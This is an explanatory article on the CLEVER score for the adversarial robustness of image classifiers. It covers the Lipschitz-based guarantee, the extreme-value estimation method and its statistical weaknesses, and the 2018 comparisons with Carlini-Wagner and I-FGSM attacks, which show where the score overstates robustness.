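# The CLEVER score for adversarial robustness: how it works and when it overstates robustness

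## What a Lipschitz constant says about adversarial robustness

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) measures how well a neural network classifier withstands small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented it as the first robustness score that works for any such classifier without attacking it. The score estimates the distance a given input can move before the classifier might change its answer. This estimate relies on a short theorem that includes a local Lipschitz constant, which is very hard to compute. Underestimating the constant makes the score too high.

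### Adversarial examples and the minimum distortion

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier labels it differently. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled all the altered photographs, including those of a bus and a temple, as ostriches. The team found similar alterations for every network and every sample it tried.

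Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy down to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds. This is relevant to CLEVER because it relies on random sampling.

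The size of a change δ to an image is usually measured with one of three norms. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, the l2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A robustness figure means little without its norm, because brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1.

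The minimum distortion for a given network and input is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that turns the input into an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues formulated this as an optimisation problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS. Later attacks also find adversarial examples that may not be the closest, so the size of the change they make (the attack distortion) is only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, which can easily be smaller. Weng and colleagues cite a 2016 linear-programming attack that found closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS did because the attack was better, not because the networks were weaker.

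A lower bound, or certificate, is a distance proved to contain no adversarial examples. The minimum distortion lies between this bound and the upper bound given by an attack. A claimed lower bound is therefore false if it exceeds the attack distortion, but it may still be false if it is smaller, because a stronger attack could find an adversarial example within the claimed distance.

### The margin and its steepest slope

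A classifier computes a score for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and answers with the class whose score is highest. Call the predicted class at the original input x₀ class c, and pick a rival class j. The margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The margin g is positive at x₀, and the prediction can change to the rival class only where g has fallen to zero. Robustness therefore depends on how fast g can fall.

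The Lipschitz constant of g over a region is the smallest number L for which

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of points x and y in the region. If g is differentiable and the region is convex, L equals the largest gradient norm found there, a standard fact that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, restate for neural networks. Convexity matters because the argument follows the straight line from x to y, and the line has to stay inside the region. A ball around x₀ meets that condition.

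If the lp norm measures changes to the input, its dual norm lq measures the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So l2 pairs with itself and l-infinity pairs with l1. A small change δ alters g by roughly the inner product of the gradient with δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that product to the lq norm of the gradient times the lp norm of δ. For example, if a function of two inputs has gradient (3, 4), a unit change in l2 can alter the function by at most 5. A unit change in l-infinity can move both inputs by 1, which alters the function by up to 7. A unit change in l1 has the largest effect, 4, when it all goes into the second input.

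Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, call the constant of g the cross-Lipschitz constant because g involves two classes. One could instead bound the constants of f_c and f_j separately and add them. The sum is a valid bound, but it can be loose. Where two class scores rise steeply together, each has a large constant even though the margin between them barely changes. One could also use a single constant for the whole vector of class scores. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) has a theorem of this type for l2 changes, in which the margin must be divided by √2 as well as by the constant, since two scores can move in opposite directions.

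### The guarantee, globally and in a ball

Put x = x₀ + δ and y = x₀ into the definition of L. It follows that

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L · ‖δ‖.

If ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀)/L, the right-hand side is positive, so the margin at the changed input is also positive and class j still scores below the original class. If we compute this ratio for every rival class, no change smaller than the smallest ratio can alter the predicted class. Weng and colleagues prove the result this way. In one dimension, the graph of g must stay between two straight lines through its value at x₀, with slopes +L and −L, and the falling line reaches zero at distance g(x₀)/L from x₀.

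Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the bound is exact for a linear classifier because the slope is the same everywhere. For other classifiers it is usually conservative, because it assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way down. This assumption enters their proof when they replace the average gradient norm along the path from x₀ to the changed input, by which they first divide the margin, with a maximum.

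Hein and Andriushchenko also supplied the local version, on which CLEVER is built. It measures L only inside a ball of radius R around x₀, and the guaranteed distance becomes

min( g(x₀)/L, R ).

A made-up margin function g with a one-dimensional input shows what the cap R is for. g equals 1 everywhere up to x₀ + 0.1, falls linearly to −1 over the next 0.001, and stays at −1 after that. The minimum distortion at x₀ is 0.1005, the distance at which g crosses zero.

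With R = 0.1, the margin is constant throughout the ball, so L is 0 and g(x₀)/L is infinite. Without the cap, the formula would give an infinite robustness radius, even though L depends only on gradients within 0.1 of x₀. With the cap, it gives 0.1, which is correct and very close to the best possible bound. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) covers this case separately in its proof, where a zero maximum means that the classifier is constant on the ball, so the ball contains no adversarial example.

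With R = 1, the ball includes the drop, so L jumps to 2,000 and the guarantee shrinks to 0.0005, which is still valid but nearly useless. Increasing R raises the cap, but it can also raise L and can never lower it. Any R gives a valid guarantee if L is correct, so Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the R that gives the largest one.

They argue that a good classifier should resemble this example, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant, taken over all possible inputs, reflects only the transitions. They compared the guarantees from global and local constants on networks with one hidden layer, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Depending on the dataset and the training method, the global guarantee averaged between 13% and 69% of the local one.

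### Why the product of layer norms is so loose

An upper bound on L is easy to get. A network is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant in l2 is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet and got values between 2.75 and 11. Ignoring the normalisation layers, the product of these bounds is about 790,000. With a constant that large, a margin of 10 certifies a distance of roughly 0.00001. The researchers noted that a large bound does not show that nearby adversarial examples exist, although a small bound rules them out.

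Scaman and Virmaux (2018) explain the geometric cause of this looseness in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. Each matrix stretches one direction more than the others. The product is exact only if, throughout the network, the direction that one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation function, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice the directions do not line up. In an idealised case with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, the product overstates the constant by a factor of about π at each activation layer, or about 100 in total for five linear layers.

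Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, max(0, x), so there is probably no efficient general method. At the start of 2018, there were few useful ways to measure the robustness of a large network. Hein and Andriushchenko had worked out their local bound for only one hidden layer, formal verification could handle only very small networks, and the product of norms gave numbers like the one above. CLEVER was meant to fill this gap with an estimate.

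Certified methods have improved since. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, still call the product of norms "highly conservative". They instead bound the local constant by computing, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take while the input stays in the ball. This gives a true upper bound, and the running time grows only linearly with the network's depth.

### Why an underestimate of L is the dangerous error

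The theorem holds as long as L is at least the true maximum, but fails if L is smaller. The later disputes about CLEVER are all about whether its estimate of L is too small.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the true Lipschitz constant is 4. The guaranteed distance is then 1/4 = 0.25. Underestimating the constant as 2 gives 0.5, twice the guaranteed distance. If the margin falls at a rate of 4 towards the boundary, there is an adversarial example at 0.25, inside the region reported as safe. Overestimating the constant as 8 gives 0.125, which is smaller than necessary but still a valid lower bound.

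Underestimating the Lipschitz constant does not always lead to a false claim, because the theorem's bound is conservative and may leave enough room for the error. If the margin fell at a rate of 1 over the first 0.6 and at a rate of 4 only after that, the minimum distortion would be 0.7, and the claim of 0.5 would still be correct. But the calculation can't distinguish this case from one where the claim is false, so the 0.5 might be a decent estimate but is no longer a certificate.

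Sampling tends to overstate robustness because the largest gradient norm among a finite set of points can fall short of the true maximum but never exceed it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how close a sampled maximum comes to the true one, so CLEVER uses a statistical theory of maxima to extrapolate beyond the sample. In the made-up example with R = 1, the drop takes up one two-thousandth of the interval, and a hundred random points all miss it about 95% of the time. Using the sampled maximum as L would then give L = 0 and a reported distance of 1, the cap, which is about ten times the minimum distortion. The cap limits the overstatement, since no score can exceed R.

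### Kinks and jumps

Hein and Andriushchenko proved their theorem for classifiers with continuous gradients, and used a smoothed version of ReLU in their experiments to meet that condition. Most networks use ordinary ReLU, which has a kink at zero where the slope switches from 0 to 1. The theorem still holds for functions with kinks, but not for functions whose value jumps, though people often call both "non-smooth".

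The made-up margin has two kinks, at the top and bottom of its drop, but the bound still holds. Weng and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks in general by redefining L as the largest one-sided slope in any direction. The straight line between two inputs crosses only finitely many kinks, and between one kink and the next the margin changes by at most L times the distance covered. Adding these changes shows that the margin changes by at most L times the whole distance, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Kinks also take up no volume, because a locally Lipschitz function has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem, which Scaman and Virmaux use.

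The slope grows as the drop narrows. It was 2,000 at a width of 0.001, and it is two million at a width of 0.000001. At zero width the drop becomes a jump. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together while their margins still differ by 2, so no finite L satisfies the definition. Classifiers have such jumps when a preprocessing step quantises the input, for instance by rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels.

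The theorem gives no guarantee for such a classifier, but the gradient formula still returns a number. The gradient is exactly zero on both sides of the jump, so the estimate of L is zero and the score is R. A large enough sample would eventually have hit the steep part of the narrow drop and corrected the error, but more sampling does not help with the jump because its steep part has no width.

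## How the CLEVER score is computed

CLEVER estimates L from random points sampled in batches. It records the largest gradient norm in each batch, fits a curve to a few hundred of these maxima, and uses the point where the curve ends as its estimate, rather than the largest norm sampled.

### The algorithm

Weng and colleagues first define the score for a single rival class j, called the target class. To compute it, the user supplies the classifier, the input x₀ and the target class, and chooses a norm p, a radius R, a number of batches Nb and a number of points per batch Ns.

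1. Set g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where c is the predicted class, and q = p/(p − 1), which identifies the dual norm.
2. Draw Ns points uniformly at random from the lp ball of radius R around x₀.
3. Compute the gradient of g at each point and take its lq norm.
4. Keep the largest of these Ns norms and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are Nb batch maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed values most probable. The upper end of the fitted distribution, â, is the estimate of L.
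7. Return the smaller of g(x₀)/â and R.

Step 3 takes little computation because backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives in training, gives the derivative of g with respect to every pixel in one backward pass, even for an input of 150,528 numbers. Steps 1 through 5 are ordinary random sampling. Step 6 is the only one meant to extrapolate beyond the largest value sampled, and step 7 applies the local theorem with â in place of L.

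The untargeted score covers a change to any other class. It is the smallest of the targeted scores, so computing it takes a run for every other class. IBM's README for the public code gives targeted scores for the image classifier ResNet-50 on a photograph of a bustard. In the l2 norm, the scores are 0.64 for chickadee, the class ranked least likely, 0.61 for pay-phone, a class picked at random, and 0.13 for ptarmigan, the class ranked second. The untargeted score can be no higher than the lowest of these, 0.13. Scores also vary slightly from run to run because the points are sampled at random.

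In all their 2018 experiments, Weng and colleagues used Nb = 500, Ns = 1,024 and R = 5, or 512,000 gradients per image and target class. On one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all classifiers trained on ImageNet. At those speeds, 500 batches take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes, but the team found that 50 or 100 were usually enough.

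ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted score for one image on ResNet-50 would take about 29 days if each of the other 999 classes needed a full run. IBM calls the untargeted score "very expensive" for datasets with many classes and suggests using the score for the class the model ranks second as a rough substitute, since that class is usually among the easiest to reach.

### Why the maxima should follow a known curve

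Extreme value theory studies the largest values in random samples. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, identifies the possible limiting distributions of the maximum without requiring much knowledge of the distribution being sampled, roughly as the central limit theorem does for averages.

Take n independent draws from a distribution, and let F(y) be the probability that a single draw is at most y. The largest draw is at most y only if all of them are, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. As n grows, the maximum crowds towards the upper end of F, so the theorem rescales it to keep its shape visible. Suppose there are numbers sₙ > 0 and mₙ for which F(sₙy + mₙ)ⁿ approaches a distribution G(y) that is not concentrated at a single point. Then G belongs to one of three families:

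- Gumbel: G(y) = exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)) for every y.
- Fréchet: G(y) = exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−k)) for y ≥ a, and 0 below a.
- Reverse Weibull: G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y < a, and 1 from a upwards.

Here *a* is the location parameter, *b* > 0 is the scale and *k* > 0 is the shape. Only the reverse Weibull distribution has a finite upper endpoint, and *a* is that endpoint.

A gradient norm sampled in the ball can't exceed L, and Weng and colleagues infer from this that the limiting distribution must also have a finite upper end. This argument excludes the Fréchet family, which arises only from distributions with no upper end, but not the Gumbel family. If the probability of landing within t of L is exp(−1/t), for instance, the draws are bounded but their rescaled maximum still tends to a Gumbel distribution. The theorem also applies only if the rescaled maximum has a nondegenerate limiting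 distribution, and it has none when the sampled quantity takes only finitely many values, as the gradient norm of a ReLU network does.

The reverse Weibull does follow when the probability of landing within t of L behaves like a power of t, say C·t^k, for small t. The probability that all n draws stay below L − t is then

(1 − C·t^k)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n·C·t^k),

which is a reverse Weibull distribution with location a = L, shape k and scale b = (nC)^(−1/k). Larger batches reduce the scale, but the location is L whatever the batch size. This is why CLEVER can take the fitted location as its estimate.

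### A worked example

Suppose the margin is g(x) = 1 − x − x|x| for a single input x, with x₀ = 0 and R = 0.5. The derivative is −1 − 2|x|, so the gradient norm is 1 + 2|x|. It rises from 1 at the centre of the interval to 2 at both ends, so L = 2. The margin at x₀ is 1, and the theorem guarantees a distance of min(1/2, 0.5) = 0.5.

The true minimum distortion is a little larger, at about 0.618. The margin only grows to the left of zero. To the right it is 1 − x − x², which reaches zero at x = (√5 − 1)/2. The guarantee is smaller because the actual slope starts at 1 and reaches 2 only at x = 0.5.

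Suppose the algorithm uses four points per batch, and the first batch is −0.45, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. The gradient norms at these points are 1.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, and the algorithm keeps the largest, 1.9. Dividing the margin by 1.9 would give 0.526, which is more than the theorem allows, although the cap R would reduce the score to 0.5.

Since x is uniform on the interval, the gradient norm is uniform between 1 and 2, and the probability that it falls within t of 2 is t. So C = 1 and k = 1, and for large n the maximum of n points approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 2, b = 1/n and k = 1. For n = 1,024, a batch maximum falls short of 2 by about 0.001 on average. A successful fit returns â ≈ 2 and a score of about 0.5.

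Sampling matters even in this example. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) compares CLEVER with Linearized Robustness, a score that takes less computation and divides the margin by the gradient norm at the input itself. The gradient norm at x₀ is 1, so Linearized Robustness is also 1, well above 0.618, the distance at which adversarial examples begin.

### What changes with hundreds of inputs

The example is easy because it has only one input, so random points often land near the steepest point. Suppose the input has d dimensions and the gradient norm varies smoothly, with a single peak inside the ball. Near the peak, the drop in gradient norm is proportional to the square of the distance from the peak. The points whose gradient norm is within t of L then fill a region whose width is proportional to √t and whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2). The shape parameter k is therefore d/2,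 or 392 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. A peak on the surface of an l2 ball gives k = (d + 1)/2, which is almost the same when d is large and matches k = 1 in the one-input example.

With k = 392, the typical gap between a batch maximum and L is proportional to n^(−1/392). Using a thousand times as many points per batch would shrink that gap by less than 2%. A reverse Weibull distribution with this shape has its upper end about 300 standard deviations above its mean, so the fit would have to estimate that end from the slight bend of a curve observed very far below it. At 1,024 points per batch, the maxima may not have reached their limiting distribution, in which case they reflect typical gradient norms more than L.

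Trained networks are not necessarily this bad. If the gradient norm varies in only a few directions, the effective dimension is the number of those directions, and k is smaller. But the theorem holds in the limit of infinite batch size, so it does not guarantee that a batch of 1,024 is large enough.

### Maximum likelihood and the upper end

Estimating an end-point by maximum likelihood is a known difficulty in statistics, because the range of the data depends on the unknown parameters and the usual theory assumes that it doesn't. Engineers meet the same problem in reversed form when they fit Weibull distributions to component lifetimes and don't know the earliest possible failure time. The standard reference is *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in a Class of Non-regular Cases* (Smith, 1985). *Nonregular Regression* (Smith, 1994) extended its results to data with explanatory variables.

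How well the method works depends on k, for reasons visible in the density of the reverse Weibull distribution,

(k/b) · ((a − y)/b)^(k−1) · exp(−((a − y)/b)^k), for y < a.

The usual theory requires the average of 1/(a − y)² to be finite, which is true only when k is greater than 2. The error in â is then roughly normal and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of batches. When k is between 1 and 2, the estimate can still converge to the right value, but its error is not normally distributed, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply.

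When k = 1, as in the worked example, the density is highest at the upper end. If we know that k = 1, the likelihood is greatest when a is as small as the data permit, so â is just the largest gradient norm sampled, and the fit adds nothing to plain sampling. When k < 1, the density is infinite at the upper end, and the likelihood grows without bound as a moves down towards the largest observation.

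Because k is not known in advance, CLEVER fits all three parameters together. For any data, an optimiser can increase the likelihood without limit by choosing some k below 1 and moving a towards the largest observation. The likelihood therefore has no overall maximum, and the software has to find a sensible local one. If it converges to the degenerate solution instead, CLEVER returns the sampled maximum, which tends to make the score too high.

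Statisticians have proposed several remedies, none of which CLEVER uses. *Discussion of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for the 3-Parameter Weibull Distribution*, a technical note from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, recommends estimating the end-point by least squares, then the other two parameters by maximum likelihood. *Statistics of the three-parameter Weibull distribution* (1987) compared maximum likelihood with Bayesian estimates and found practical advantages in the Bayesian ones. In *Bayesian likelihood methods for estimating the end point of a distribution*, Hall and Wang multiplied the likelihood by a prior distribution for the end-point.

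In practice, a small k is probably less of a problem than a large one. When k is small, many sampled points land near the steepest place, so the largest sampled gradient norm is close to L. In the worked example, the largest of 512,000 gradient norms would typically fall short of 2 by about 0.000002. A large k satisfies the conditions of the usual theory, but L can then be far above every sampled gradient norm.

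### The goodness-of-fit test

Weng and colleagues checked their choice of distribution with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the observed batch maxima and the fitted distribution. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the data came from the fitted distribution. They counted an image as passing if its p-value was above 0.05.

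Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks with three kinds of target class and two norms, for a total of 66 combinations. In 40 of them, 100% of the images passed. The lowest shares, between 93.3% and 98.2%, all came from an MNIST network with bounded ReLU, an activation function with a ceiling on its output. Every other network reached at least 98%. They concluded that the fitted upper end is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

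These pass rates are suspiciously high. A correctly calibrated test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of samples even when the hypothesis is true, so perfect reverse Weibull data should have passed about 95% of the time. The rates are probably higher because the team fitted the distribution to the same batch maxima they tested it on. Standard p-values are valid only if the distribution was chosen without looking at the data. Here, fitting three parameters brought the curve closer to the observations, which makes the test reject less often than it should. Fitting to half of the batches and testing on the other half would have avoided this.

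We would learn little about the upper end from even a strict version of the test. With 500 batch maxima, the test rejects only if the gap exceeds about 0.06, but a misfit confined to the top 1% of the maxima can't produce a gap much larger than 0.01. The upper end also lies beyond all the observations.

A fit can pass the test even when its estimate of L is far too low. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one reverse Weibull distribution has a = 2.1, b = 0.2 and k = 20, and another has a = 3.9, b = 2 and k = 200. Both are centred near 1.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.013, and their cumulative curves are never more than about 0.011 apart. With 500 observations, the test would almost never tell them apart. For a margin of 1, however, the first gives a score of 0.48 and the second a score of 0.26. If L were really 3.9, a fit that produced the first distribution would pass the test comfortably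 and give a score nearly twice the guaranteed distance.

The pass rates support the claim that reverse Weibull curves describe the bulk of the batch maxima, but not the further claim that â ≈ L. Testing that claim requires a comparison with networks whose Lipschitz constants are known.

### The older method based on slopes

Before CLEVER, Wood and Zhang (1996) used extreme values to estimate a Lipschitz constant in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. They sampled pairs of points, computed the slope between each pair (the change in the function divided by the distance), and applied extreme value theory to the largest slopes. Their method needs no gradients, but they developed it for functions of one variable.

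Weng and colleagues used the slope-based method to compute robustness scores for eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and compared them with the distortions found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time. In all 48 combinations of network, target and norm, the average score was larger than the average attack distortion, so it could not be a lower bound. Before capping at R, the l2 scores were between 2.3 and 22 times the attack distortion. Some l-infinity scores exceeded 1, the largest change that a pixel allows, and one average reached 5.3. The team left the method out of its ImageNet tests because it had already failed on these smaller networks.

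The failure arises mostly because a slope between two points captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the line joining them. In one dimension that is the whole gradient, but in d dimensions a random line typically captures about 1/√d of the gradient's l2 norm, which is 1/28 for MNIST and 1/55 for CIFAR-10. The steepest of about a thousand random lines captures roughly 3.3 times as much, which is still only about an eighth of the norm on MNIST and a seventeenth on CIFAR-10.

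If the slope-based method used about as many samples per batch as CLEVER, its l2 scores should therefore be about 8 times CLEVER's on MNIST and 17 times on CIFAR-10. For the undefended convolutional networks with a random target class, the published averages are 9.62 against 1.23 on MNIST (a factor of 7.8) and 2.50 against 0.146 on CIFAR-10 (a factor of 17). Because CLEVER samples gradient norms, it doesn't have to guess the direction of steepest change, but it still has to find where in the ball the gradient norm is largest.

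### How recent work classifies CLEVER

In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues give CLEVER its own category, extreme value theory, among methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. They describe it as scalable and often tight in practice, but note that it provides no formal certificates. They contrast it with convex relaxations and integer programming, which offer much stronger guarantees but require much more computation.

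*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that don't need this estimate because their designers fix an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in advance. Computing a certificate then takes one forward pass instead of hundreds of thousands of gradient computations.

Research papers that mention CLEVER in passing describe it less consistently. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* accurately calls it an attack-agnostic estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists it among attempts to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, though â can be above or below the constant. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) describes CLEVER as a reliable and well-established measure of local robustness, but uses the idea only to predict how hard an attack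 will be.

The term "CLEVER score" can also refer to a different quantity. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites the 2018 metric, but the score it reports for each class of network traffic is an average distance in feature space.

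## The 2018 tests on eleven image classifiers

A successful attack can sometimes show that â is not close to L, even when the batch maxima fit well. Weng and colleagues attacked eleven networks and compared the size of the distortion in each successful attack with the CLEVER score for the same image. Most of the average scores were below the average attack distortions, as lower bounds should be, but a few were above, including all three targeted l2 averages for one defended network.

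### Networks, attacks and target classes

Four of the networks classified MNIST digits and four classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Each set of four included a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer and the softplus activation, a smoothed ReLU. The other three were a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN) and two defended versions of it, one using defensive distillation and the other bounded ReLU. The three ImageNet networks were public versions of Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

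The stronger attack in l2 was the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Given a target class, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other score − target score, 0).

The second term becomes zero once no other class scores above the target. The attack tries several values of the constant c and keeps the smallest successful change it finds.

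The other attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), is better suited to l-infinity. It repeatedly changes each pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the target class more likely, while keeping the pixel within ε of its original value. Weng and colleagues tried eight values of ε between 0.01 and 1 for each image and kept the best result. Both attacks succeeded on every image, although I-FGSM needed 250 or 500 steps on the distilled networks instead of the usual 50.

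The targeted tests used 500 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, excluding any that a network misclassified. Each image had three targets: a random class, the network's least likely class, and its second most likely class. The team also ran untargeted attacks on the eight smaller networks, using 100 images.

### What an attack can refute

An attack distortion can refute a score but not confirm it. If an attack reaches the target class at a distance Δ smaller than the image's targeted score s, the score is not a lower bound. The margin fell from g(x₀) to zero or below over a distance of Δ, so L must be at least g(x₀)/Δ, provided that Δ is within the sampling radius. CLEVER's estimate of L, â, was at most g(x₀)/s, so it was too low by a factor of at least s/Δ.

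If the average score exceeds the average attack distortion over the same images, the score must exceed the distortion for at least one image, and at least one image must have a ratio s/Δ no smaller than the ratio of the averages. But a score can exceed the distortion for one image even when the average score is below the average distortion. For example, if two images have scores of 1.5 and 1 and attack distortions of 1 and 3, the average score is 1.25 and the average distortion is 2, but the first score is still wrong because it exceeds that image's distortion.

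CW did not always find the smallest average change. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with the least likely target, its average l2 change was 2.065, while I-FGSM's was 1.540, even though I-FGSM was designed for a different norm. A CLEVER score between those two numbers would have looked safe if CW had been the only attack tested.

### The average scores

The table gives the l2 averages from the targeted tests, with scores above the CW distortion in bold.

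| Network | Least likely: CW | Score | Random: CW | Score | Ranked second: CW | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 2.575 | 1.409 | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | **1.383** |
| MNIST CNN | 2.377 | 1.257 | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST distilled | 2.644 | 1.532 | 2.240 | 1.340 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST bounded ReLU | 2.349 | **3.312** | 1.923 | **2.565** | 1.404 | **1.583** |
| CIFAR MLP | 1.123 | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | **0.599** |
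| CIFAR CNN | 0.836 | 0.156 | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR distilled | 2.065 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR bounded ReLU | 0.407 | 0.140 | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In 28 of the 33 comparisons, the average score is below the average distortion. For untargeted attacks, the average score is also below the average distortion in every case, in both norms. IBM's README shows the same pattern for a photograph of a bustard. The CW attack needed changes of 0.16, 0.82 and 0.85, and the corresponding scores were 0.13, 0.61 and 0.64.

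The l-infinity scores did even better. Only one average was above an attack's (0.014 against 0.013 for I-FGSM, on the CIFAR-10 MLP), and that difference could be mostly rounding. But the l-infinity test was easier to pass. On ImageNet, with the second-ranked class as the target, the I-FGSM averages were 0.010 or 0.011, at the smallest ε the team tried. Smaller changes would probably have worked, since CW got down to 0.006 on MobileNet without trying to minimize the l-infinity change. Carlini and Wagner's earlier l-infinity attack needed only 0.006 on Inception-v3 in the average case, half the I-FGSM figure of 0.012 for random targets, though on different images. The ImageNet scores, between 0.001 and 0.003, are below all of these.

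The scores in the five bold entries can't be lower bounds for every image. The ratio of score to distortion is highest for the CIFAR-10 MLP, at 2.3 (0.599 to 0.262), so L was at least 2.3 times the estimate for at least one image. For MNIST with bounded ReLU, the ratios are 1.41, 1.33 and 1.13.

The MLP scores are oddly similar across targets. On the CIFAR-10 MLP, CW needed a change more than four times as large for the least likely class as for the second-ranked class, but the three scores are within 4% of each other. The MNIST MLP scores vary just as little. Without this oddity, the MLP results would seem the more damaging, because softplus has no kinks and these networks have only one hidden layer, about the easiest conditions for the theorem.

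The untargeted score on the CIFAR-10 MLP averages 0.219, so other classes must often have scored far below the second-ranked one. But in the CW attacks, the second-ranked class was almost as easy to reach as any other (a distortion of 0.262 against 0.253). A mix-up of target classes when computing the MLP scores would produce this pattern. Weng and colleagues report that the scores and attacks used the same targets, but the published averages can't rule out a mix-up. The bounded ReLU scores fall from the least likely class to the second-ranked one, as the distortions do, so there is no similar reason to doubt them.

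### Inception-v3, image by image

For ImageNet, Weng and colleagues also counted the individual images whose score exceeded the attack distortion. The figures for the CW attack in l2 are below.

| Network | Least likely | Random | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

All three networks have average scores below the average distortions, so the averages did not show that up to a quarter of the Inception-v3 scores were wrong. These percentages are minimum error rates, because a stronger attack would find smaller distortions and could only add images to the count.

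I-FGSM contradicted none of the ImageNet scores. This is weak support for the l2 scores, because I-FGSM's average changes were 2.6 to 9.3 times as large as CW's. For example, with the least likely target on Inception-v3, I-FGSM needed an average change of 2.244, while CW needed 0.628.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that Inception-v3 did worse, but say that the score and the distortion differed only slightly for the images concerned. They plotted the differences for random targets but did not report an average for those images. They also argue that the small gap on most images shows that CW is nearly optimal. If so, the score would be a good guide to what the best possible attack could do.

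A small excess may not matter much to someone who wants a rough idea of the minimum distortion, but it matters to someone who wants a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agreed that the method has a soundness problem. CLEVER's creators, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), set a similar standard in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, asking for a score that is not trivially small but is smaller than the distortion an attack finds. About a quarter of the Inception-v3 scores for the least likely class do not meet this standard.

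The small gaps also don't establish that the scores are reliable. Even with the exact L, the theorem's guarantee is usually conservative. A score close to the attack distortion may mean that the network is almost linear around the image and the attack almost perfect, or that â is too low, which raises the score and offsets the guarantee's conservatism. The comparison with attacks can't distinguish between these explanations.

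The comparison also could not easily have counted against the score. Weng and colleagues took a small gap between the score and the CW distortion as a sign that CW was strong, and suggested that a large gap might point to a better, undiscovered attack. They excused the scores above the distortion because the excess was small. On this reading, only a score far above an attack distortion, like the one for the CIFAR-10 MLP, would clearly count against CLEVER.

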